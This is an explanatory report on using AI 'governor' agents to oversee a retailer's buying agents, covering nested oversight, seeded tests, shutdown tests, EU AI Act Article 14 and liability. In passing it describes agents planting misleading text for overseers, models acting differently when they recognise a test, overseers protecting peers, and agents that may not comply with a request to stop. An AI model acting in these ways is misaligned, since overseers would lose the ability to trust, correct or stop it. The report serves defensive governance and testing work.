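Debate has by far the best figure, but a judge would score 50 percent there by flipping a coin. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they hid their flaws better.

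A chain of guards, which Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, divides a large capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted guard for an even stronger model. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, because the task favours guards, and the final opponent is 800 points more capable than the first guard. In a single step, the guard is 400 points behind. With two steps of 400 points each, both games are even. In general, with n equal steps, the guard is behind by 800/n − 400 points at each step:

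| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.6% |

Four steps work best here, though even that chain fails two times in three. Adding a fifth step makes each game slightly easier but creates another chance to fail.

If a guard has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, a chain of guards is less likely to succeed than a single guard. With a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9.1 percent of the time, and two steps succeed only 5.8 percent of the time. A company should therefore add steps only when each guard has that advantage.

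These chains describe how a developer might vet a series of increasingly strong models, more than how a retailer would monitor its agents day to day. Engels and colleagues also multiply the chances as if the steps were independent, although one dishonest model that passed as trustworthy could ruin every later step. The opponents were following instructions to deceive, and in Wargames another model decided who had won. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about real deployments. The finding that the result depends heavily on the game is more useful, because a company can choose the game its overseer plays.

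A retailer can give its auditor large advantages over the buying agent it oversees. The auditor can read the supplier's records, take as long as it needs over a suspicious order and compare hundreds of orders at once, while the buying agent isn't told which of its orders will be examined. Some controls, such as a daily spending cap, also don't depend on how capable the overseer is relative to the agent, as the Etzionis argued using the example of a household circuit breaker. But if an overseer has to judge whether a complicated contract is a good deal, a company should be reluctant to use one much less capable than the agent.

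### Misleading an overseer

An overseer can also be misled by the text it reads. Messages, web pages and the agent's own account of its work may contain false claims or instructions aimed at the overseer. An attacker may have planted them, or the agent may have written them only to finish its task. More capable overseers may resist this better, but nobody can guarantee that one will resist every time.

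A company can reduce the risk by giving the overseer less to read and less power to misuse. Auto mode's classifier receives limited inputs for this reason, though this causes some wrong refusals. Limiting an overseer's powers has fewer drawbacks. If an overseer can refuse orders but not place them, someone who deceives it can get a bad order approved only if another agent has already proposed it and it is within the hard limits.

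### Who watches the governor?

In *GaleStorm™*, Young, Teske and Thornton ask "who audits the auditors?" when AI systems audit other AI systems. If every overseer needs its own overseer, the chain never ends.

Each level of oversight can review fewer decisions than the one below it. The retailer's governor gives 6,000 verdicts an hour. An auditor could re-examine 1 percent of them, or 60, and a person could read one in 20 of those, or three an hour. The chain can then end with evidence that people can check themselves, such as a supplier's invoice or a count of the kettles in the warehouse. Like any sampling, this will probably reveal frequent failures but may miss rare ones.

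Young and colleagues propose to end the regress with competition and financial incentives. In their design for checking medical bills and financial transactions, several AI agents examine each case, and no legal entity may supply more than two of them. Whoever runs the check puts down a deposit. After the verdict, anyone affected has 15 to 60 minutes to challenge it, at the risk of losing a smaller deposit, and a successful challenger receives part of the checker's deposit.

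In a simulation of this scheme by Young and colleagues, challengers earned too little and left when fraud became rare, and fraud then returned. They therefore add a permanent challenger, such as the insurer, which keeps looking even when it finds nothing. The same lesson applies to any company that pays auditors for each problem they find. The rest of the design is largely untested, and its developers have an interest in it. Some of their figures also need checking. They write that reviewing 1 percent of 14 billion yearly insurance claims, at two minutes each, would take over 12,000 full-time auditors, but it would take about 2,300 if each worked 2,000 hours a year.

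The governor's failures are expensive because its permissions cover every agent. Suppose each of the retailer's 200 agents may spend $10,000 a day. An attacker who takes over one agent can spend $10,000 that day, but one who takes over the governor can spend $2 million if it holds the passwords for all 200. The governor can also break down and block everything, which stops all 200 agents at once.

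The retailer could run ten governors with 20 agents each, so that a takeover of one exposes $200,000. This reduces the worst case, but not necessarily the average loss. If each governor has a 1 percent chance of being taken over in a year, the average loss is $20,000 a year with either one large governor or ten small ones, because ten governors are taken over ten times as often but each takeover exposes a tenth as much. The worst case is no smaller if all ten run the same software and one flaw lets an attacker take over all of them.

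Giving the governor narrower powers reduces both the worst-case and the average loss. The governor can hold a key that approves an order only if a buying agent has also signed it, and the payment system can independently enforce each agent's daily cap. An attacker who controls the governor then also needs a compromised buying agent to spend anything, and can spend no more than that agent's cap.

Separation of duties does the same for people and software that could interfere with the governor. One team writes the policy, another runs the governor, and a third receives the auditor's reports. The governor cannot edit its own rules, and nobody can loosen a rule alone. The drawback is that if a faulty rule blocks every order on the busiest day of the year, finding a second person to approve the repair may take an hour. The retailer can let one person tighten a rule while requiring two to loosen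 it, but that won't speed up the repair of a rule that is too tight.

### Testing the overseer

The retailer can measure how often its overseers fail. As with human reviewers, it can insert harmful actions that it has prepared itself, called seeded cases, and count how many the overseers miss. Separate software should intercept each seeded order before it reaches the supplier.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of an overseer's miss rate. An overseer that misses 10 of 100 seeded cases could have a true miss rate from about 5 to 18 percent. If it catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate is probably below 1 percent, because an overseer that missed 1 percent would have only a 5 percent chance of catching them all. Running 300 cases at five a day takes two months.

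The retailer can use the same cases to measure shared errors if both overseers judge all of them. Suppose each overseer misses 100 of 1,000 cases, and 55 of those misses are the same cases. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5, so the second overseer adds less than it seems to. If they share only 12 misses, their errors are almost independent.

Seeded cases test only for harms that someone thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The cases should therefore look like ordinary traffic, arrive at random times and change regularly. They should also reach the overseer in exactly the same form as real actions, given Khullar and colleagues' finding about fixed examples. The retailer also needs to seed harmless cases, or it will reward an overseer that blocks everything.

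Dietrich suggests another test, in which the overseer judges identical cases with and without signs that someone is monitoring it. If the verdicts differ consistently, its results under observation don't reliably predict how it will judge cases in normal work. The retailer could vary other facts in the same way, for example by stating in half the cases that a bad report will shut the agent down. The retailer has to run each version several times, because some models give different answers to identical inputs.

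An independent audit of the governor is a stronger check because the team that runs a governor may unintentionally choose easy cases. An outside auditor should design its own cases and keep some of them secret, as Apollo Research did when it tested auto mode. The auditor should also compare the governor's log with the orders suppliers received, and check who changed the rules and when. The audit describes the governor only as it was when tested. If the retailer switches the governor to a new model, it needs to repeat at least the seeded tests before relying on the result.

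### A final human stop

All these safeguards can fail together, so a person needs a way to stop the agents and the governor. Researchers don't yet know whether an agent will comply with a request to stop, but they can now test this more easily. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method for inserting a shutdown request partway through a recorded run of an agent and recording whether the agent halts or continues. The request carries a digital signature that the agent can verify, because an outsider could easily disable an agent that obeyed any text telling it to stop. The researchers applied the method to seven models, mostly on programming tasks.

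But stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. The retailer can use an account that none of the software can access to shut down its agents and governor and cancel the credentials they use to reach suppliers and banks. The peer-protection experiments are a good reason to keep the overseers, as well as the agents, out of that account.

People are too slow to be the main defence. In the earlier example, the buying agent placed 300 wrong orders in the 15 minutes before anyone noticed. Caps and automatic limits have to limit the damage in those first minutes, and the human stop is for when the automatic controls are themselves at fault. To make sure the stop works in an emergency, the retailer should practise it a few times a year, with staff who know which orders and payments it will leave unfinished, and measure the time from the first alarm until the last agent loses access.

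## Who is accountable when software oversees software?

Nobody can sue, fine or dismiss a governor agent, so people and companies have to answer for its mistakes. Contracts largely determine who is responsible. EU law will also require that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. A governor agent can help a company meet this requirement, but it cannot replace the human overseers.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

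Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Buying kettles isn't on the list, so Article 14 probably doesn't cover the buying agent. It would cover an agent the retailer used to choose its shop staff.

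The duty does not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include employment, education and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the duty starts on 2 August 2028.

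*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that human beings ("natural persons") can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

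The provider, which develops the system, must make this oversight possible. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign the oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the deployer's duty is in Article 26.

### Can a governor satisfy the duty?

Article 14 does not seem to require a person to approve every action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that one always be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) likewise describes an overseer as someone who can step in without taking part in each decision. The article's special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, supports this reading. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers would have had little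 need for that rule if every decision already needed a person's approval.

A governor can count as one of the safeguards that a provider builds into a system. Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, explains Article 14 and mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. A spending cap enforced outside the agent fits that description well. Nannini and colleagues argue that such external constraints are necessary because training may have rewarded a model for evading oversight, and a prompt cannot reliably undo that.

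But under the same recital, the system should also respond to its human operator. If nobody at the retailer can lift the governor's veto or cancel its approval, the governor has replaced human oversight instead of supporting it. Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission from authority. A governor can deny permission for a forbidden action, while authority means that the right person makes an informed judgement about a consequential one. They find that no existing enforcement software determines how much human authority each action needs. *Better Together* identifies another purpose of human oversight that a governor cannot serve, which is to make someone accountable where AI systems have no legal liability of their own.

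The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may also require a person to take part in the decision itself. Article 22 restricts significant decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". If the retailer's recruitment agent rejects an applicant, a governor's approval does not make that decision any less automated.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed argument that people can oversee an agent without watching it. A person first writes an "agenda" of rules, values and conditions for escalation. The agent works within it, and the person then reads what happened and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14. A governor could enforce the agenda, but the person would have to keep reading and revising for this to qualify as human oversight.

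Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires the provider to design oversight measures and explain them to the deployer, but does not clearly require the deployer to carry them out. The retailer could buy a recruitment agent with an excellent review screen and hardly use the screen, as long as it assigned a qualified person to oversight and met its basic monitoring duties.

The best reading is that a governor can support human oversight if people can understand, overrule and stop it. This is still an interpretation, and Nannini and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

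### Official guidance

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is more specific about when a person should decide. It asks organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, and gives four triggers: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set. An $8,000 kettle order might count as high stakes, and a fourth identical order in an hour as unusual behaviour. In a case study, Singapore's regulator also recommends running kill switches on a system the agent cannot tamper with.

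The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement by scientists rather than a government, includes AI-assisted oversight among the forms of human oversight, alongside approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review. It recommends that developers build the screens and pauses that human overseers need, and that deployers choose a mix of methods that suits each action's risk and reversibility. When agents delegate work across companies, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the oversight consistent. The Consensus would also relax approvals for agents that prove reliable. That is sensible for routine orders, but an agent's record on those orders reveals little about how it will handle its first contract dispute.

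The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. It treats the decision to adopt agents as a security matter. Like the other two documents, it gives advice on reasonable care that a court might consider, but none of the three establishes who pays for a mistake.

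Under a test from Spain's data protection authority, described by Nannini and colleagues, an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people. A retailer's customer service agent combines all three if it reads customers' emails, looks up their records and closes their accounts. The retailer could have a person confirm each closure, or remove the agent's power to close accounts.

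### If the governor allows a harmful order

If the governor allows all four orders of 400 kettles each, the retailer has 1,200 too many and owes the supplier an extra $24,000. The supplier will expect the retailer to pay, because the retailer's agent placed the orders with valid credentials.

A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong information about fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The decision does not bind other courts, but most would probably be just as unsympathetic to a retailer that blamed its governor agent.

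The retailer might have a better argument if the supplier knew the orders were a mistake. But it is hard to say what a selling agent "knows". Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the software's programmer had known or believed, and upheld the trades. This approach is harder to apply to a language model because no programmer wrote its replies.

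The retailer could then try to recover its loss from the company that runs the governor. Suppose the retailer pays this vendor $500 a month, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees. Even if the vendor was entirely at fault, it would pay at most $6,000, leaving the retailer with the other $18,000. The retailer also has to show that the vendor broke a promise. One miss wouldn't prove that the vendor broke a promise to catch 90 percent of harmful orders, but the second order would clearly prove that it broke a promise that no agent would exceed a daily cap of $10,000.

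Baum and colleagues sort such failures by their cause. Their categories concern moral responsibility rather than legal liability, and cover one person supervising agents, not several companies' agents dealing with one another. They are still useful for working out who should explain a loss. Applied to the kettles, with the vendor as provider, they give:

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
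| The policy had no spending cap | The retailer |
| The policy had a cap, but the software could not represent it properly | The vendor |
| The software held the right cap but did not enforce it | The vendor |
| The logs had shown repeated orders for weeks, and nobody had read them | The retailer |
| The policy was reasonable and the software worked, but harm still occurred | The retailer owes an explanation but may not deserve blame |

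More than one row can apply. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that one party's responsibility reduces another's, so the retailer and the vendor may both owe a full explanation. A court would still have to divide the $24,000 between them.

The maker of the governor's language model is harder to hold liable, because the retailer may have no contract with it. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the directive also gives courts grounds to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove.

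The directive doesn't cover the loss from the surplus kettles, however, because it compensates individuals for injury and for damage to their property or data, not companies for financial losses. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent whose bad financial advice costs a client money, but it seems doubtful that the directive covers this either, because its preamble excludes purely economic loss. The EU has also withdrawn its separate proposal on AI liability, as *Humanwashing* (2026) records. The dispute over the kettles would therefore depend mostly on contracts and national law.

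### If the governor blocks a good order

Now suppose the governor wrongly blocks an order for 400 kettles that the retailer needs for its November sale, and the retailer loses $4,000 in profit. If the retailer runs its own governor, it has nobody to claim from. If a vendor runs the governor, the contract may well exclude liability for lost profits. The supplier loses a sale too, but it usually has no right to an order it never received.

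The supplier has a stronger case if the governor blocks a payment the retailer already owes. The retailer is then late and is responsible under the contract, whatever caused the delay.

A contract can also distort the governor's decisions. If the vendor pays for harmful orders that get through but not for good orders that are blocked, it will want the governor to block too much. The retailer should therefore negotiate a remedy for both errors. For blocked good orders, the remedy could be a lower fee in any month when they exceed an agreed rate.

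Compensation paid months later is a poor substitute for reversing a wrong veto while the order still matters, and the law offers little help in getting one reversed. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but not to a reversal, when a high-risk system contributes to certain decisions about them. A rejected job applicant might use it, but a supplier whose order was blocked could not.

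The companies therefore need to write an appeal process into their contracts that specifies who can appeal, how soon they will get an answer, and which person can overturn the veto. That person should not be the one who wrote the rule. Baum and colleagues argue that the right to demand an answer depends on whose interests the policy should protect, and that it holds even if nobody can reconstruct the software's reasoning. On that view, the supplier could appeal against a marketplace's veto, and the marketplace would have to say more than "the model flagged it."

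Whether people can hear these appeals depends on the false-alarm rate. If the governor wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the retailer's 6,000 hourly actions, it makes 24 such errors an hour. If a quarter of those lead to appeals that take five minutes each, hearing them takes half an hour of work every hour. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it would take more than six hours.

Appeals also give the retailer a one-sided view of its policy. Companies complain when the governor blocks their orders, but nobody appeals against an approval that benefits them. If the retailer revises the policy only in response to appeals, the policy will gradually become too lenient. The retailer should also review a sample of approvals.

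### If a rollback harms someone else

Suppose the governor cancels a mistaken kettle order and the truck booked to carry it. The truck was also going to deliver a furniture maker's tables, but the carrier calls off the whole trip, and the furniture maker loses a $5,000 sale.

The furniture maker's contract is with the carrier, so it will probably complain to the carrier first. The carrier may be able to charge the retailer for cancelling late, and the retailer may be able to recover part of that charge from the vendor of its governor. Any of these contracts may exclude or limit the claim. The furniture maker could also try to sue the retailer directly, but many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial loss between parties that have no contract with each other.

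Reversing a deal can breach a contract. In the *Quoine* case, the exchange cancelled the trades the next day. The court held that this was a breach because the exchange's own terms made completed trades irreversible. A marketplace could also be in breach if its governor reversed an obviously mistaken kettle order without a contractual right to do so. The marketplace should therefore state in its terms when the governor may reverse a deal and who then compensates the people affected.

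Responsibility is clearer if the rollback affects personal data. If the retailer restores an old copy of its customer database, it may bring back records that customers had asked it to delete. Nannini and colleagues report that when a company deploys an agent and decides how and why personal data is used, Spain's data protection authority holds the company responsible for what the agent does with that data. The retailer therefore cannot pass this responsibility to its governor.

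Insurance might cover some of these losses, but Nannini and colleagues write that traditional insurers are adding broad exclusions for AI and that specialist insurers cover only narrow risks. The retailer should check its policy before relying on it.

### What people still have to do

People have to write the policy, decide escalated cases, hear appeals, test the overseers and stop the system when it fails. A language model can draft a rule, but someone at the retailer has to decide how much the company is willing to lose on a bad order.

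Policy work also includes looking for patterns that aren't visible in any single decision. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It turns down students' requests for supervision, each for a plausible reason, and over several months the students get too little help. The retailer might similarly find that its governor blocks nearly every new supplier, although each veto looks reasonable.

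For individual actions, the retailer can divide the work by how reversible an action is and how much is at stake:

| Can the retailer undo it? | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Editing a draft order: the governor decides, and the auditor checks a sample | Reorganising the stock database, with a tested backup: the governor decides, and a person checks the result that day |
| Only by compensating someone | A $200 order: the governor decides, within the daily cap | A $50,000 order: a person approves it first |
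| No | Giving a supplier a delivery address: the governor applies a fixed list of what agents may disclose | Sending customer records to a new company: one person decides and a second confirms |

The retailer then has to check that its reviewers can handle the resulting cases. At five minutes a case, a reviewer who is busy 70 percent of the time can decide about eight an hour. If the limits send two reviewers 40 cases an hour, the retailer needs more reviewers, slower agents or higher limits.

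Nannini and colleagues propose holding only the actions that depend on a pending decision, and checking them again before they run. The buying agent could keep ordering toasters while a person considers the kettles.

### Does the human role become ceremonial?

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an essay that a user posted on a European Commission forum, argues that people can take on legal liability for AI decisions without really reviewing them, as when a radiologist signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. It says automated governance makes this worse, because the governor produces a clean compliance report, the company presents it as proof of care, and nobody checks whether it is true. AI companies can also profit from both the agents and the tools that oversee them.

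Nannini and colleagues cite a similar warning from the legal scholar Melanie Fink that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing the blame for failures that the overseer had no realistic way to prevent. People performed badly at approving routine commands, so a signed approval should not be treated as strong evidence of effective oversight.

The essay goes too far when it treats one law firm's failure to catch invented citations as conclusive proof that no human review can work. Its remedy, building models that behave correctly in the first place, does not help a company that has to decide today how to run its agents. But it is right that a record of approvals cannot prove that anyone exercised judgement. Baum and colleagues accept that their own method could become "oversight theatre", producing well-kept documents without affecting what the agents do.

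The best reply is to give people fewer decisions and then test whether their involvement makes a difference. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), Fink's commentary on Article 14 evaluates oversight by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A reviewer can provide real oversight with five minutes, access to the supplier's records and the power to refuse an order without asking a manager, but not with ten seconds and a sales target to meet.

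*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the retailer has a reviewer and a stop button, while an experiment would measure how many planted errors the reviewers correct. The retailer should also record what the reviewer saw at the time, as *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, another post on the Commission's forum, recommends. If the reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the retailer should give them more time or better information instead of adding a second signature, and should limit what the agents can do until the results improve.
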